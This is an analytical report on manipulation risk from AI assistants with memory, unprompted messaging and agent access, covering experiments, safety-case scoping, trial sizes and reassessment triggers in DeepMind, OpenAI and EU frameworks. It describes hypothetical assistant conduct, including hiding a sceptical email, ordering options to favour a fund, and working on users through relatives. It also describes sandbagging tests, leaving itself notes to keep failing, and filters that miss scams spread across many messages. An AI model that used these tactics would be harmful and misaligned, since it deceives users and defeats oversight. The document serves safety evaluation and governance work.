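### Experiments with proactive assistants

*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of who starts the conversation. It compared an AI that opened a conversation about the user's content feed with a version in which the user had to begin. People rated the AI's initiative 5.61 out of 7 for acceptability, and their sense of control did not differ significantly between the versions.

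This result eases the concern that the assistant would annoy users, but it provides little evidence about whether the assistant influences them. A person can feel fully in control while an assistant steers them, and covert steering works best when they feel that way. The design was also unusually restrained. The AI waited until the user had scrolled past about twenty items, offered choices, and changed nothing until the user clicked. It then replaced only 20 to 30 per cent of the items at a time. An assistant without these limits might produce a different result.

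*Out of sync* (2026) followed 17 student teams, each of which worked with the same AI teammate in five weekly sessions. The teammate joined the discussion when certain triggers occurred, without waiting for a question. Team chats, surveys and spoken reflections showed that the students' responses developed on three different timescales. A tester who relied on one measure, such as a survey, could therefore miss a change that appeared earlier or later in another. Nine teams had a teammate designed to help with thinking and eight had one designed to be supportive. All 17 teammates took the initiative, so the study can't separate the effect of initiative from the effect of having an AI teammate.

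Mitchell and colleagues note that controlled trials lasting several weeks require participants to use a chatbot at scheduled intervals. This keeps the amount of contact similar between groups, which helps researchers study memory but prevents them from measuring whether outbound messaging makes people talk to the model more often, which might be one of its main effects. To measure this, researchers would need to give everyone the same model and memory, have the model write first to a random half, and let people stop replying. They could then compare the number of conversations as well as the effect of each one.

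### Changing what a person sees

A model with agent access can influence people by arranging what they see and whom they meet, as well as through what it writes to them. Suppose the model favours a particular fund. In conversation, it would have to argue for the fund, and the user could object. With access to the user's email, it could leave a sceptical message from the user's sister out of the morning summary. It could also list the fund first in search results, or schedule a meeting with the fund's salesperson before one with an independent adviser.

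El-Sayed and colleagues call this altering the choice environment. Their examples include setting defaults, anchoring people on a first figure and selecting only favourable evidence. People also do some of these things in conversation, but there the user is more likely to know that someone is making a case. A user who reads a list of funds may think it is neutral.

This is manipulation because it bypasses the user's reasoning about the missing evidence. They might reason perfectly well from the information they have, but they believe it is a fair selection, so they can't weigh what the assistant left out. Tests that search a model's messages for guilt, flattery or false urgency can miss this, because every message could be polite and accurate.

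Drafting gives a model a milder form of the same influence. If the assistant drafts a reply to an employer, the user may correct a sentence or two but leave the draft's overall position unchanged. The model can also influence the user through third parties. An assistant that emails the user's sister to arrange a family dinner could mention the investment as if it were already settled, and her congratulations might make it harder for the user to back out.

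There is some evidence that agents can affect how people communicate with each other without persuading them of anything. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) reports interviews with people whose employers had placed an AI agent in their team chats. In one case, the agent found a design document that everyone had overlooked when a colleague posted it a month earlier. But one participant suspected that their team was using the chat less since the agent arrived, and others had moved to private chats without it, for example to discuss hiring. These are individual accounts without a comparison group, and nobody suggested that the agent was trying to manipulate the teams.

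### Levels of permission

A developer can grade agent access by how much the user still has to approve.

| Permission | What the assistant can do | What the user still controls | How it could influence the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read email, files and calendars | All changes to them | Use private facts, choose its moment, select what goes into a summary |
| Drafting | Prepare emails, bookings or orders | Whether to use the draft | Provide a starting point that the user mostly keeps |
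| Action after approval | Send, book or buy when the user confirms | Each action | Choose which options to present and how to describe them |
| Action within standing limits | Filter email, accept meetings or spend up to a set amount | The limits | Take many small steps that nobody checks individually |
| Unsupervised action | Use any connected tool as it sees fit | Whether to disconnect it | Change the situation before the user finds out |

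Real products mix these levels. Pulse had read-only access to Gmail and Google Calendar in the background if the user allowed it. OpenAI's *Release notes* describe ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot buy things after the user reviews the seller, items, total and card and authorises the payment with their face or fingerprint. A scheduled task may need approval to send a message or change data in another app, in which case it pauses until the user has reviewed the action. Business administrators can control which actions are possible and which permissions persist, so the same task may need approval in one company and run on its own in another.

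The levels rank an assistant's power to act better than its power to influence. Even with read-only access, if the user stops opening the inbox and relies on the assistant's daily briefing, the briefing determines which messages they hear about. Omitting a message then has much the same effect as deleting it, though the mailbox is unchanged. Conversely, an assistant may be able to turn the lights off without asking, but that tool is of little use for steering someone's finances. A developer therefore needs to consider which tools the assistant has as well as how much supervision it gets.

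An assistant may also exceed its permission while doing the task well. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) shows people four simulated week-long records of an agent's work, such as scheduling and grocery shopping. In one, the agent repeatedly acts when it should have asked first, and in another it keeps asking although the user has told it to go ahead. Every task is done correctly, so participants' trust ratings reflect how the agent treated its permission rather than whether it made mistakes. A similar design could test whether people notice when an agent's independent actions start to favour a particular result.

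### Several instances with shared memory

An instance is one running copy of a model. A product may run one instance to sort email, another to chat with the user and a third to shop. If they share memory, the email instance can record that the user will receive a bonus on Friday, and the chat instance can suggest an investment that afternoon.

A single instance with the same tools could do all this, but several instances can work at the same time and reach the user through more channels. OpenAI states that texting a dot uses the same memory and connected tools as talking to it in the app. After a user ends a conversation in one channel, an assistant that knows how it went may therefore raise the same subject in another.

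Dividing the work also makes it harder to review. In the example, the email instance saved a fact and the chat instance offered financial advice, so someone who checks only one of their records may see nothing unusual.

Memory shared between users would extend the problem to groups. If a couple's assistants shared notes, an assistant could use what one partner said in confidence to influence the other. A product can prevent this by keeping users' data apart. When someone shares a ChatGPT task, for example, the recipient gets the task's title, instructions and schedule but not the creator's memories, past chats or connected data.

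### Can users simply ignore notifications?

Most people ignore many of their notifications and can turn them all off. ChatGPT users can pause a task, delete it or change how it notifies them, and inactive tasks may pause automatically. Because users have these controls, outbound messages have less power over them than a salesperson at the door does.

But an assistant doesn't need a high response rate to increase how often people talk to it. In the earlier calculation, the user ignored four messages out of five and still had about 70 per cent more conversations than before. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Someone who is lonely or worried about money might reply more often, so the people most at risk could be in frequent contact with the assistant even when the average response rate is low.

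Some messages are also hard to ignore because the assistant is useful. A user who wants updates about a delivery or a medical appointment may not want to mute the channel, even if it also carries investment suggestions. Separate controls for reminders and suggestions would help. A message can have some effect even if the user doesn't reply, since they may read it on the lock screen.

A developer could test the objection by measuring how often messages lead to conversations and whether some users respond far more than others. If few users respond, even among those who are lonely or in financial difficulty, outbound messaging adds little to the risk.

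### Are agents easier to check than conversation?

An agent's actions leave clearer evidence than a gradual change in a user's beliefs. A purchase has a seller, a price and a date, and a confirmation step lets the user stop it. It is much harder to identify when, over fifty friendly conversations, a user came to trust a bad investment. A confirmation screen would be a strong safeguard if unwanted purchases were the only way the assistant could cause harm.

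Asking the user to confirm a purchase works less well against manipulation because it checks whether the user agrees, and a user whom the assistant has already persuaded will agree. A fingerprint proves that the right person approved the payment, but that person may not have seen the evidence against the purchase.

The protection also depends on who is confirming. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tested assistants that propose actions to simulated users, running each of 50 scenarios four times. With an assistant based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the simulated user accepted 80 per cent of proposals when played by GPT-5-mini and 50 per cent when played by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the figures were 71 and 35 per cent. Only the user model changed in each comparison, so the gap reflects differences between users. Real people may differ in other ways, but a developer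 shouldn't assume that every user checks proposals as carefully as its testers do.

Logs have the opposite weakness, because they record what the assistant did but often not what it left out. A log might show that the assistant summarized twelve emails but not that it skipped a thirteenth. A developer can fix this by keeping the full list of emails or search results alongside the selection the user saw, but then someone has to compare them. At ChatGPT's limit of 720 event-triggered runs a day, a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would need six hours to check one user's daily runs. Records can also have gaps. For example, OpenAI's compliance records for businesses include scheduled tasks but not the links people use to share them.

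Automated review would help with the volume, but it has to cover more than one message at a time. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial content filters on 250 simulated week-long romance scams, checking each message separately. None of the filters correctly identified any of the scams. OpenAI's filter flagged 19 per cent of the conversations, but only because it misclassified harmless remarks as abuse. In contrast, Meta's filter caught 98 per cent of simulated tax scams, whose messages were openly threatening. The researchers recommend tools that can follow a relationship over time, which these filters were not designed to do.

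Confirmation is most useful when the user can check a proposal against information that the assistant did not select. For a large investment, the product could show the fund's official documents and a list of alternatives from an independent source, and make the user wait a day before confirming. The assistant should not be able to message the user about the investment during that day.

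## How to state the scope of an inability claim

A safety case can rely on a deployment restriction, such as a limit on unprompted messages or a one-day wait before a large investment, only if it mentions that restriction. If the company writes only that "the model lacks dangerous manipulation capability", a reviewer cannot tell which restrictions the claim depends on, and an engineer who removes one has no reason to think the change affects the claim.

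Makers of automated vehicles deal with a similar problem by declaring an operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend a vehicle to work. The usual definition, quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) calls these declarations a key instrument in several regulatory frameworks.

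In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes extending the idea to AI systems in general. Most assessments of algorithms cover a system's general properties and leave out its operating conditions. But a car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm, and aviation regulators approve particular aircraft designs, not "generic" vehicles. Khlaaf suggests that developers declare the application, the people involved, the interfaces and other points of contact, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the assets at stake. None of these categories covers how long a person uses a system or what it remembers about them, so a claim about manipulation needs to state these too.

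The comparison with vehicles has limits. An operational design domain is written for a vehicle that is assumed to be trying to drive safely, whereas an inability claim is about a model that is assumed to be trying to manipulate people, so the declared limits have to hold even if the model looks for ways around them. But it is easier to tell whether a model is within its limits, because the company always knows whether it has switched memory on, while a car has to detect rain.

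### What the claim must specify

The table lists what a developer needs to state, with example entries for the company's assistant.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact version, and whether the claim covers further training | Version 3.2, no further training |
| Memory | What the product stores, for how long, and any other way text can pass between sessions | Notes on any subject, deleted after 90 days |
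| Account linking | Which devices, apps and outside services share one identity | One account on phone and web, with email connected |
| First contact | Who may start a conversation, and how often | The user at any time, the assistant once a day |
| Channels | Text, voice, video, notifications | Text only |
| Tools and permissions | What the model can read, change, send or buy, and who approves it | Reads email and calendar, changes nothing |
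| Instances | How many copies can reach one person, and whether they share memory | One per user |
| User groups | Ages, countries and any groups the claim leaves out | Adults in the UK |
| Languages | Each language the developer tested | English |
| Time horizon | How long one person uses the product | 90 days |
| Harm threshold | What counts as harm, and how many people it may affect | Set out in the rewritten claim below |

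Some of these entries matter more than they may appear to. For example, two groups of users who share a language can respond differently. In the public policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen an existing belief and to donate. The number of instances can matter even if they share no memory. Dassanayake and colleagues count the ability to pursue a plan across separate instances as part of strategic planning, since copies of the same model may arrive at the same plan independently.

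For each limit, the developer should also state whether the product or the model enforces it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates control-based limits, which depend on design choices such as disabling a tool, from intrinsic limits, which depend on the model itself. One of its examples of an intrinsic limit is "System X cannot initiate tasks or alter parameters without explicit human instruction." In the chat window, though, that sentence would be true only because the company never built outbound messaging, so the limit would be control-based.

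Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that safety cases for AI most often make conditional claims of this kind. But many of the comparative claims, such as "no worse than the previous version", had no numerical threshold and did not show that the system used for comparison was safe.

### Direct and indirect arguments

Once the company has set out the conditions, it has to show that the model fails to manipulate people under them. Dassanayake and colleagues describe direct and indirect ways to show this. They wrote about AI systems that might manipulate staff at the company that built them, but both kinds of argument can also apply to consumer products.

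In a direct argument, testers have the model attempt manipulation in situations that resemble the deployment and show that it fails. Dassanayake and colleagues think realistic tests need human participants and a wide range of settings and targets. Developers usually train models not to manipulate, so testers may have to use a version trained only to follow instructions, or train the model further to bring the behaviour out. As an example of an acceptable result, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest 99 per cent confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1 per cent of the time on each task.

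In an indirect argument, testers show that the model lacks an ability that manipulation requires, such as planning or theory of mind. They choose a benchmark for each ability and set a score below which the model counts as too weak. This is much cheaper, because many of these benchmarks need no volunteers. But Dassanayake and colleagues consider it less convincing, because it assumes that the testers have thought of every way the model could manipulate someone. Strength in one ability can also make up for weakness in another. A model that understands people well but plans poorly might still manipulate someone in a short conversation.

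Product features can make up for a model's weaknesses. A scheduler that prompts the assistant every morning does part of its planning, and a stored note about a user's fear means the model doesn't have to infer it. Dassanayake and colleagues therefore want conservative thresholds, with a buffer for tools, fine-tuning and scaffolding that developers add after release. They don't say how large the buffer should be, but a company could estimate it from its previous model. If a scheduler and stored notes raised that model's planning score by 15 points, the limit for the new model should be at least 15 points below the score that would cause concern.

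Either argument can fail if the model sandbags, that is, if it deliberately does badly in tests. One check is to add random noise to the model's weights. A model that lacks the ability should get gradually worse, while a sandbagging model may improve at first because the noise disrupts the sandbagging. In a long trial where the model has memory, a model that detects the trial in the first week could also leave itself a note to keep failing.

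### A template from cybersecurity

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) shows how to get from a broad inability claim to specific tests. It starts with the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then identifies risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a person without technical training uses the system to find security flaws in critical national infrastructure.

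They then choose proxy tasks for each risk model, such as puzzles that involve finding a string of characters hidden in a computer system. To pass, the AI system must not raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Finally, they choose the test set-ups. The model might work alone with a browser and other tools, or a person might work with it through a chat interface.

A risk model for the assistant could combine a fraudster who hides instructions in an email, daily messages based on stored notes, and a user who is worried about money. The proxy task could be to sell that user a fictitious fund. In the last step, the company would decide which of the product's features to switch on for the test.

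Parts of the template are hard to apply to manipulation. A computer can check whether the model found the hidden string, so testers can run thousands of attempts overnight, but a test of whether the model can manipulate someone over three months takes three months to run. Goemans and colleagues also start with the easiest risk models, because a system that fails at those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. Manipulation has no such clear order of difficulty. Results also vary by subject, so the company would have to test several.

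The template also includes "defeaters", specific reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. One is that commercial pressure could lead testers to pick tasks the system does badly on. A reviewer of the company's original safety case could add that the testers left memory off.

Feakins and colleagues criticise the template because it gives evidence but no argument for one claim, that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. The company's twenty-minute result would have the same weakness if the company presented it alone.

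Goemans and colleagues do not give a number for acceptable risk, because they think current evaluations cannot support one. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest a limit of 0.1 per cent, but it applies to success on a test task, so the two positions are compatible. The company can count successes on the task and still rely on judgement to decide what they mean for risk in the real world.

### How many people a test needs

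Suppose the model's true success rate is exactly 0.1 per cent. The chance that it fails in all of n independent trials is 0.999ⁿ. To rule out a rate this high with 99 per cent confidence, the company needs enough failures in a row for that chance to be at most 1 per cent:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,602.9

The company therefore needs 4,603 trials without a success. If the model succeeds once, the number rises to roughly 6,600. Dassanayake and colleagues apply their limit to each task separately, so ten tasks would take 46,030 trials.

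The time each volunteer spends with the assistant affects the cost more than anything else. If the company pays volunteers £10 an hour, 4,603 twenty-minute conversations cost about £15,000. If each volunteer instead uses the assistant for fifteen minutes a day over 90 days, the cost is about £1 million.

The company cannot save money by testing the same people repeatedly. If 460 volunteers have ten conversations each, and anyone who resists once will always resist, the 4,600 conversations provide no more information than 460 trials, which can only show that the rate is below about 1 per cent. For a claim about 90 days of use, one trial is one person using the model for 90 days.

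The requirement of no successes is also strict. A model with a true success rate of 0.01 per cent, a tenth of the limit, would still have a 37 per cent chance of at least one success in 4,603 trials.

A more serious difficulty is that people sometimes make bad choices without the model's influence, which is why Akbulut and colleagues compared the model with information cards. Suppose 5 per cent of people would choose the bad fund anyway, and the model has no effect. The company would need about 950,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 99 per cent confidence, that the model adds less than 0.1 percentage points. A limit of 0.1 per cent is practical only for outcomes that hardly ever occur without the model, such as giving a password to a stranger.

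### Binding the claim to one configuration

The company could limit its claim to the exact configuration it tested. It would need one set of trials, plus evidence from engineers that the released product has the same weights, memory settings and messaging limits as the tested version. This is the cheapest option at first, but if any of these change, the claim no longer covers the product.

An AI product can change without any action by the company that sells it. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on models run by other companies, which may update those models without notice. A firm that builds an assistant on someone else's model may be unable to keep even the weights fixed.

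API access weakens a claim that a model cannot manipulate people, because one version of the model may run in thousands of customers' configurations at once. The developer could forbid customers from sending unprompted messages, but it would then need evidence that they comply.

With open weights, the model itself can vary as well. Tse and colleagues want developers to consider a distribution of possible variants instead of a single deployed system. They describe four groups who might use the weights, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. Skill in one group soon benefits the others, because once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and published the result, ordinary users can download it. Similarly, one programmer can publish a free companion app with features such as memory and messaging for everyone else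 to run.

A developer can postpone the problem by releasing a model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how GLM-5.3 went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group and an API, and later to the public as downloadable weights. The developer could make a separate claim for each stage, but once the weights were public, a claim about a single configuration would cover very little of the model's use. Goemans and colleagues add that a developer cannot effectively take an open model offline if the safety case proves wrong, so the developer has to anticipate more in the case from the start.

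### Testing the most enabling configuration

The company could instead claim that the model fails to manipulate people in every configuration within a given range, and test the one that helps the model most. If the model fails with every feature on, the company infers that it would also fail with fewer features on.

OpenAI used similar reasoning before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it with web browsing for biology and as a coding agent for hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's "High" capability level in both fields, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. A similar test for manipulation would also need to give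 the model memory, accounts, messaging, and people to talk to over a long period.

Cross-session memory, persistent accounts, outbound messaging and agent access can each be on or off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations. Testing all 16 separately, with 4,603 trials each, would take 73,648 trials, about seven times the number of people in Akbulut and colleagues' nine studies. The table compares this with designs that need fewer trials. An interaction is an effect that features have together beyond the sum of their separate effects.

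| Design | Trials | What the company must assume |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 configurations separately | 73,648 | Nothing about interactions |
| The 8 configurations with an even number of features on | 36,824 | Features do not interact, so their separate effects predict the other 8 |
| All features on, plus the 4 configurations with one feature off | 23,015 | No configuration with fewer features is worse than these 5 |
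| All features on | 4,603 | No feature ever makes manipulation less successful |
| All 16 configurations sharing one sample | 4,603 | No configuration is much worse than the average |

Testing only the configuration with every feature on accounts for interactions that help the model manipulate people. It can miss cases where one feature weakens another, for instance if daily messages make users warier. Also testing the four configurations with one feature off is a reasonable check for this.

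The design with eight configurations is a fractional factorial, in which the company tests a planned selection of combinations and uses the results to predict the rest. It suits features that work independently, but the May message to the worried user depends on several features working together.

A full factorial design spreads one sample across all 16 configurations, so each would get about 288 people. If the model never succeeded, the company would know that the average success rate across configurations was below 0.1 per cent, but the rate with every feature on could still be as high as 1.6 per cent.

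Factorial designs work better with an outcome that varies from person to person, such as a change in belief on a 100-point scale. With about 785 people, the company would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a feature that shifts beliefs by 0.2 standard deviations. It could use the same people to test all four features, because each feature is on for half of them. To detect an extra effect of the same size that appears only when two features are combined, it would need about 3,140 people, and for three features about 12,600. The company could use such a study to find the most dangerous combination and then run the 4,603 trials on that one.

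All these figures are for features that are either on or off. If each feature had three settings, such as no messages, weekly messages and daily messages, there would be 81 configurations, and testing each one separately would take 372,843 trials. The company would also have to decide which settings help the model most, and the answer could differ between selling an investment and isolating someone from their family.

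### Stating when the claim lapses

A claim can also specify when it stops applying. Buhl and colleagues recommend that the scope of a safety case include any time limit, the changes it already covers and the changes that require an updated case. In their sketch, the developer must prepare a new safety case once its buffers for better prompting, scaffolding and extra training run out.

Robotics researchers treat operating limits in much the same way. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes a hospital robot that may be able to navigate a crowded corridor, though hospital policy bars it from doing so at certain hours. If the robot leaves its permitted domain, the safety guarantees no longer hold and it switches to a safe fallback. Lee and colleagues describe similar claims for AI systems, which might halt, do less or hand over to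 a person. The assistant could, for example, stop sending unprompted messages if a fault left its notes stored for more than 90 days.

To support a claim like this, the company needs test results for the range and evidence that someone, or some part of the product, will detect when a condition is no longer met. Buffers require more testing. If the company expects new tools to make manipulation five times as successful within a year, it has to show a success rate below 0.02 per cent today, which takes 23,024 trials without a successful manipulation.

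The method fails if nobody notices that the claim has lapsed. A date or a memory setting is easy to check, but the developer may not hear about a better scaffold that one of its API customers has built. Conditions can also change while every setting stays the same, for instance if people who used the assistant for errands begin to confide in it. Noticing is not always enough. Goemans and colleagues warn that harm may occur faster than a developer can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model. If the weights are open, the developer cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

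### A broad claim rewritten

The company can combine a range, a test of its most enabling configuration and an expiry date. Suppose it has run a 90-day trial of the assistant. It could then replace "the model lacks dangerous manipulation capability" with the following:

> Even if the model tries to manipulate users, the assistant running the version 3.2 weights raises the share of people who make a harmful investment within 90 days by less than 2 percentage points. A harmful investment means putting at least half of a £100 payment into a fund that the person rejected when fully informed. The claim covers adults in the UK who use the assistant by text in English. It covers any configuration in which the assistant keeps notes for at most 90 days, links them to one account, messages the user first at most once a day, can read but not change email and calendars, and runs as one instance per user.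 The claim lapses after one year, or earlier if the company changes the weights or exceeds any of these limits.

The claim assumes that people treat a fictitious fund and a £100 payment much as they would their savings, and that the testers got close to the model's best performance. It also assumes that volunteers resemble ordinary users, that no feature makes manipulation less successful, and that better prompting over the year will not push the effect above the limit.

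The main evidence would be the trial, in which 4,000 people used the assistant with every feature at its limit. For half of them, the testers told the model to promote the fund the person had rejected, and for the other half they gave it no hidden goal. In the first group 60 people made the harmful investment, compared with 52 in the second. The difference is 0.4 percentage points, and the company can be 99 per cent confident that the true effect is below about 1.6 points. Engineers would add records showing that the product deletes old notes and blocks a second unprompted message on the same day. The testers would document how they tried to get the model to succeed.

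The claim has large known gaps. For ethical reasons, the company excluded people in serious debt, although they may be the easiest to manipulate. It also did not test children, voice conversations, other languages, or subjects such as health and relationships. The claim does not cover API customers, users who paste in older conversations, or anyone who has used the assistant for more than 90 days.

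The limit of 2 percentage points is also a choice. If a million people use the assistant and the model tries to manipulate all of them, the claim could be true even if this led to nearly 20,000 additional harmful investments. To support a limit of 0.5 percentage points instead, the company would need about 23,000 people in each group.

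## What current frameworks and laws treat as a reason to reassess

The company's rewritten claim lapses if the assistant exceeds one of its stated limits, for instance by sending two unprompted messages in a day. A condition like this is a reassessment trigger, meaning that the developer must reopen its earlier assessment when the condition is met. The company chose this trigger itself, and other AI developers have published their own. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have also written triggers into rules for the most advanced models.

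If a company adds memory to its chat window or lets the model write to users first, but doesn't change the model's weights, most of these rules probably wouldn't require it to reopen its manipulation assessment. Some cover manipulation but base reassessment on changes to the model, while others base it on new product features but leave out manipulation. The main exception is the EU's code of practice.

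### Google DeepMind's test for later versions

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model against its critical capability levels, including the one for manipulation, before the first external release. Under version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, a later version of the model needs another full assessment only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google DeepMind believes that the increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks. A version that has improved only at geometry might meet the first condition, but it would hardly undermine a finding about manipulation.

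Google DeepMind checks for new capabilities by examining saved versions of the model after each round of post-training, the training that follows the first and largest training run. It considers where each version came from, its size, its input and output types, and its scores on general benchmarks. It may also run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

On a narrow reading, launching a memory feature is not a reason to reassess, because no round of post-training has ended. A check run anyway would find the same size and benchmark scores, because the weights are the same. The framework's glossary treats different versions as one model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run, which suggests that the wording on versions was written with training in mind.

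A broader reading starts from the purpose of the assessment. The framework defines critical capability levels for "models or systems", and Google DeepMind considers affordances as well as capabilities when it identifies risks. Adding memory lets the product do things over several months that it could not do before, which many people would call a new capability. It also weakens any justification based on single conversations. On this reading, both conditions would hold.

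The narrow reading fits the wording better, so an employee who followed the clause literally could approve the memory feature without asking for a new assessment. This is less of a problem because Google DeepMind also says in the framework that it will seek to test with appropriate scaffolding, computing power and other augmentations, so that it also assesses "systems that will likely be produced with the model". If the company already expects to add memory, it has reason to include memory in the first assessment, and the later launch would then add nothing new to assess.

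This works only if the testers know what the product team is planning. In 2026, after the 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google announced Personal Intelligence, which gives Gemini access to a user's email and photos. A tester could have anticipated such a feature, but the manipulation test in the report used single conversations with no access to personal data. The words "seek" and "appropriate" also leave Google DeepMind a good deal of discretion.

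Post-market monitoring, or watching how a model behaves and what people do with it after release, could catch what the first assessment missed. Google DeepMind uses it as a source of evidence and may update its safety cases and safeguards in response. However, it prepares a safety case only for a model that has reached a critical level. It accepts a model that has reached none of these levels because such a model should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to severe harm. Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of them, so Google DeepMind had no safety case on manipulation to update. Monitoring could still lead the company to repeat the assessment, but its framework doesn't specify any finding that would require this.

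Google DeepMind expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly, and gives this as one reason not to require more costly security for models that could cause it. Slow harm allows more time for monitoring, provided that someone compares conversations over time.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a trigger that fits the example much better. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. One such case is an existing model whose deployment conditions have changed significantly, for instance through "significant new features", so that the earlier report on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. Memory and outbound messaging could both qualify without any change to the weights. In unclear cases, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made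 up of internal leaders, decides whether the framework applies.

The framework also separates two reasons why a misaligned model might be unable to cause harm. The model may lack the capability to act autonomously, or it may lack the output channels or means of persisting that it would need, which the framework calls "system architecture". A decision to leave out memory would belong under system architecture. If the company recorded it there, an engineer who proposed adding memory could see that this would remove a safeguard.

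OpenAI has removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, so the framework's reasons to reassess a model don't cover manipulation. The remaining tracked categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI might have to reopen its biological assessment if ChatGPT gained a tool for ordering laboratory supplies, but the framework would not require a similar reassessment for a feature that made ChatGPT better at exploiting lonely users.

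OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California law and the EU code, covers manipulation. OpenAI describes the risk as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. An assistant that steers its own users towards bad investments does not closely resemble these examples, although it might resemble them more if it had enough users.

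For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI commits to updating its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. One example it gives is a model whose use or integration into OpenAI's systems materially increases risk. Adding memory to ChatGPT is an integration of this kind, so this framework has a trigger that covers both manipulation and product features.

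OpenAI would need some evidence about manipulation to tell whether the risk had increased. It calls its approach exploratory and believes that system-level measures, such as monitoring after release, may address many of the risks better than testing beforehand. There is a good argument for this view, since testing the bare model reveals little about a product with memory. But without a measurement from before the launch, OpenAI will struggle to show that the new feature increased the risk. Monitoring also finds harm only after users have been exposed to it.

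### How the EU code treats manipulation

The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how providers of the most advanced models can manage systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. It also helps providers show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have signed it, and xAI as having signed only the safety chapter. The chapter's triggers for reassessment therefore apply to the most advanced models that Anthropic and xAI offer in the EU, whatever the two companies' own policies require.

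Every signatory to the safety chapter must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The chapter defines harmful manipulation as strategic attempts to distort what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do, whether by persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the individual. It gives particular weight to influence that spans several exchanges and that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect. Memory could make a model better at both this kind of influence and personalised targeting.

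The definition requires a large scale. An assistant that manipulated a few hundred customers would probably not meet it, but the same assistant might if it had a hundred million users. The Code also lists the number of end users as a possible source of risk, so a product's risk could grow simply because more people use it.

For each of the four risks, signatories have to define measurable tiers based largely on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's published framework has tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but for manipulation it has only a statement that the approach is exploratory. The published document is a summary, so the version OpenAI gives regulators may contain more. On the public evidence, though, it is hard to see how the company would decide that a model had moved to the next manipulation tier.

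The chapter applies to providers of models, not to AI systems, but signatories accept that they should consider the system around the model as far as they can reasonably foresee it, including other software that someone may integrate the model into. The chapter's list of risk sources includes affordances such as access to tools, the degree of human oversight, and interactions with other AI systems. The list does not name memory or outbound messaging, but it is open-ended and covers the model's configuration and the context in which a provider offers the model.

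### When a signatory must update its report

Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also describe the provider's assumptions about how people would use the model and build it into systems.

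The company in the example would have to state in such a report that its evidence came from single conversations without memory. It could then list "the product gains memory" among the conditions that would end the justification. If it later added memory, that condition would be met, and the company would have to reassess the justification and update the report.

A company that listed nothing of the kind could still have to update. The general test is whether it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined, and Samwald and colleagues give several examples that fit a feature launch:

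- The model's affordances change materially, for instance because it gains access to additional tools.
- The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, changes materially.
- Something happens that materially undermines the external validity of earlier tests, meaning how well they predict behaviour outside the test.

Giving a model email access directly fits the first example. Giving it memory fits the second, and also the third if the original test lasted twenty minutes. All three can occur without a change to the model's weights.

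The deadline for the assessment is less clear, because it depends on whether memory counts as a change to the model. If a "deliberate change to a model" triggers the update, the provider must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time", so users could have the new feature for weeks or months before the assessment is complete.

The chapter's glossary supports a broad answer, because it gives "versions with access to different tools" as an example of different versions of one model. This implies that a provider can create a new version without training anything. On this view, giving the assistant email access is a deliberate change to the model. Memory is a slightly harder case because the product only adds text to the model's input, and a scheduler that starts a conversation each morning is harder still. A provider could argue that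 these change the system but not the model. However, signatories agree to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Given that purpose, it would be odd to require an assessment before a small round of extra training but let a provider release a product with months of memory before assessing it.

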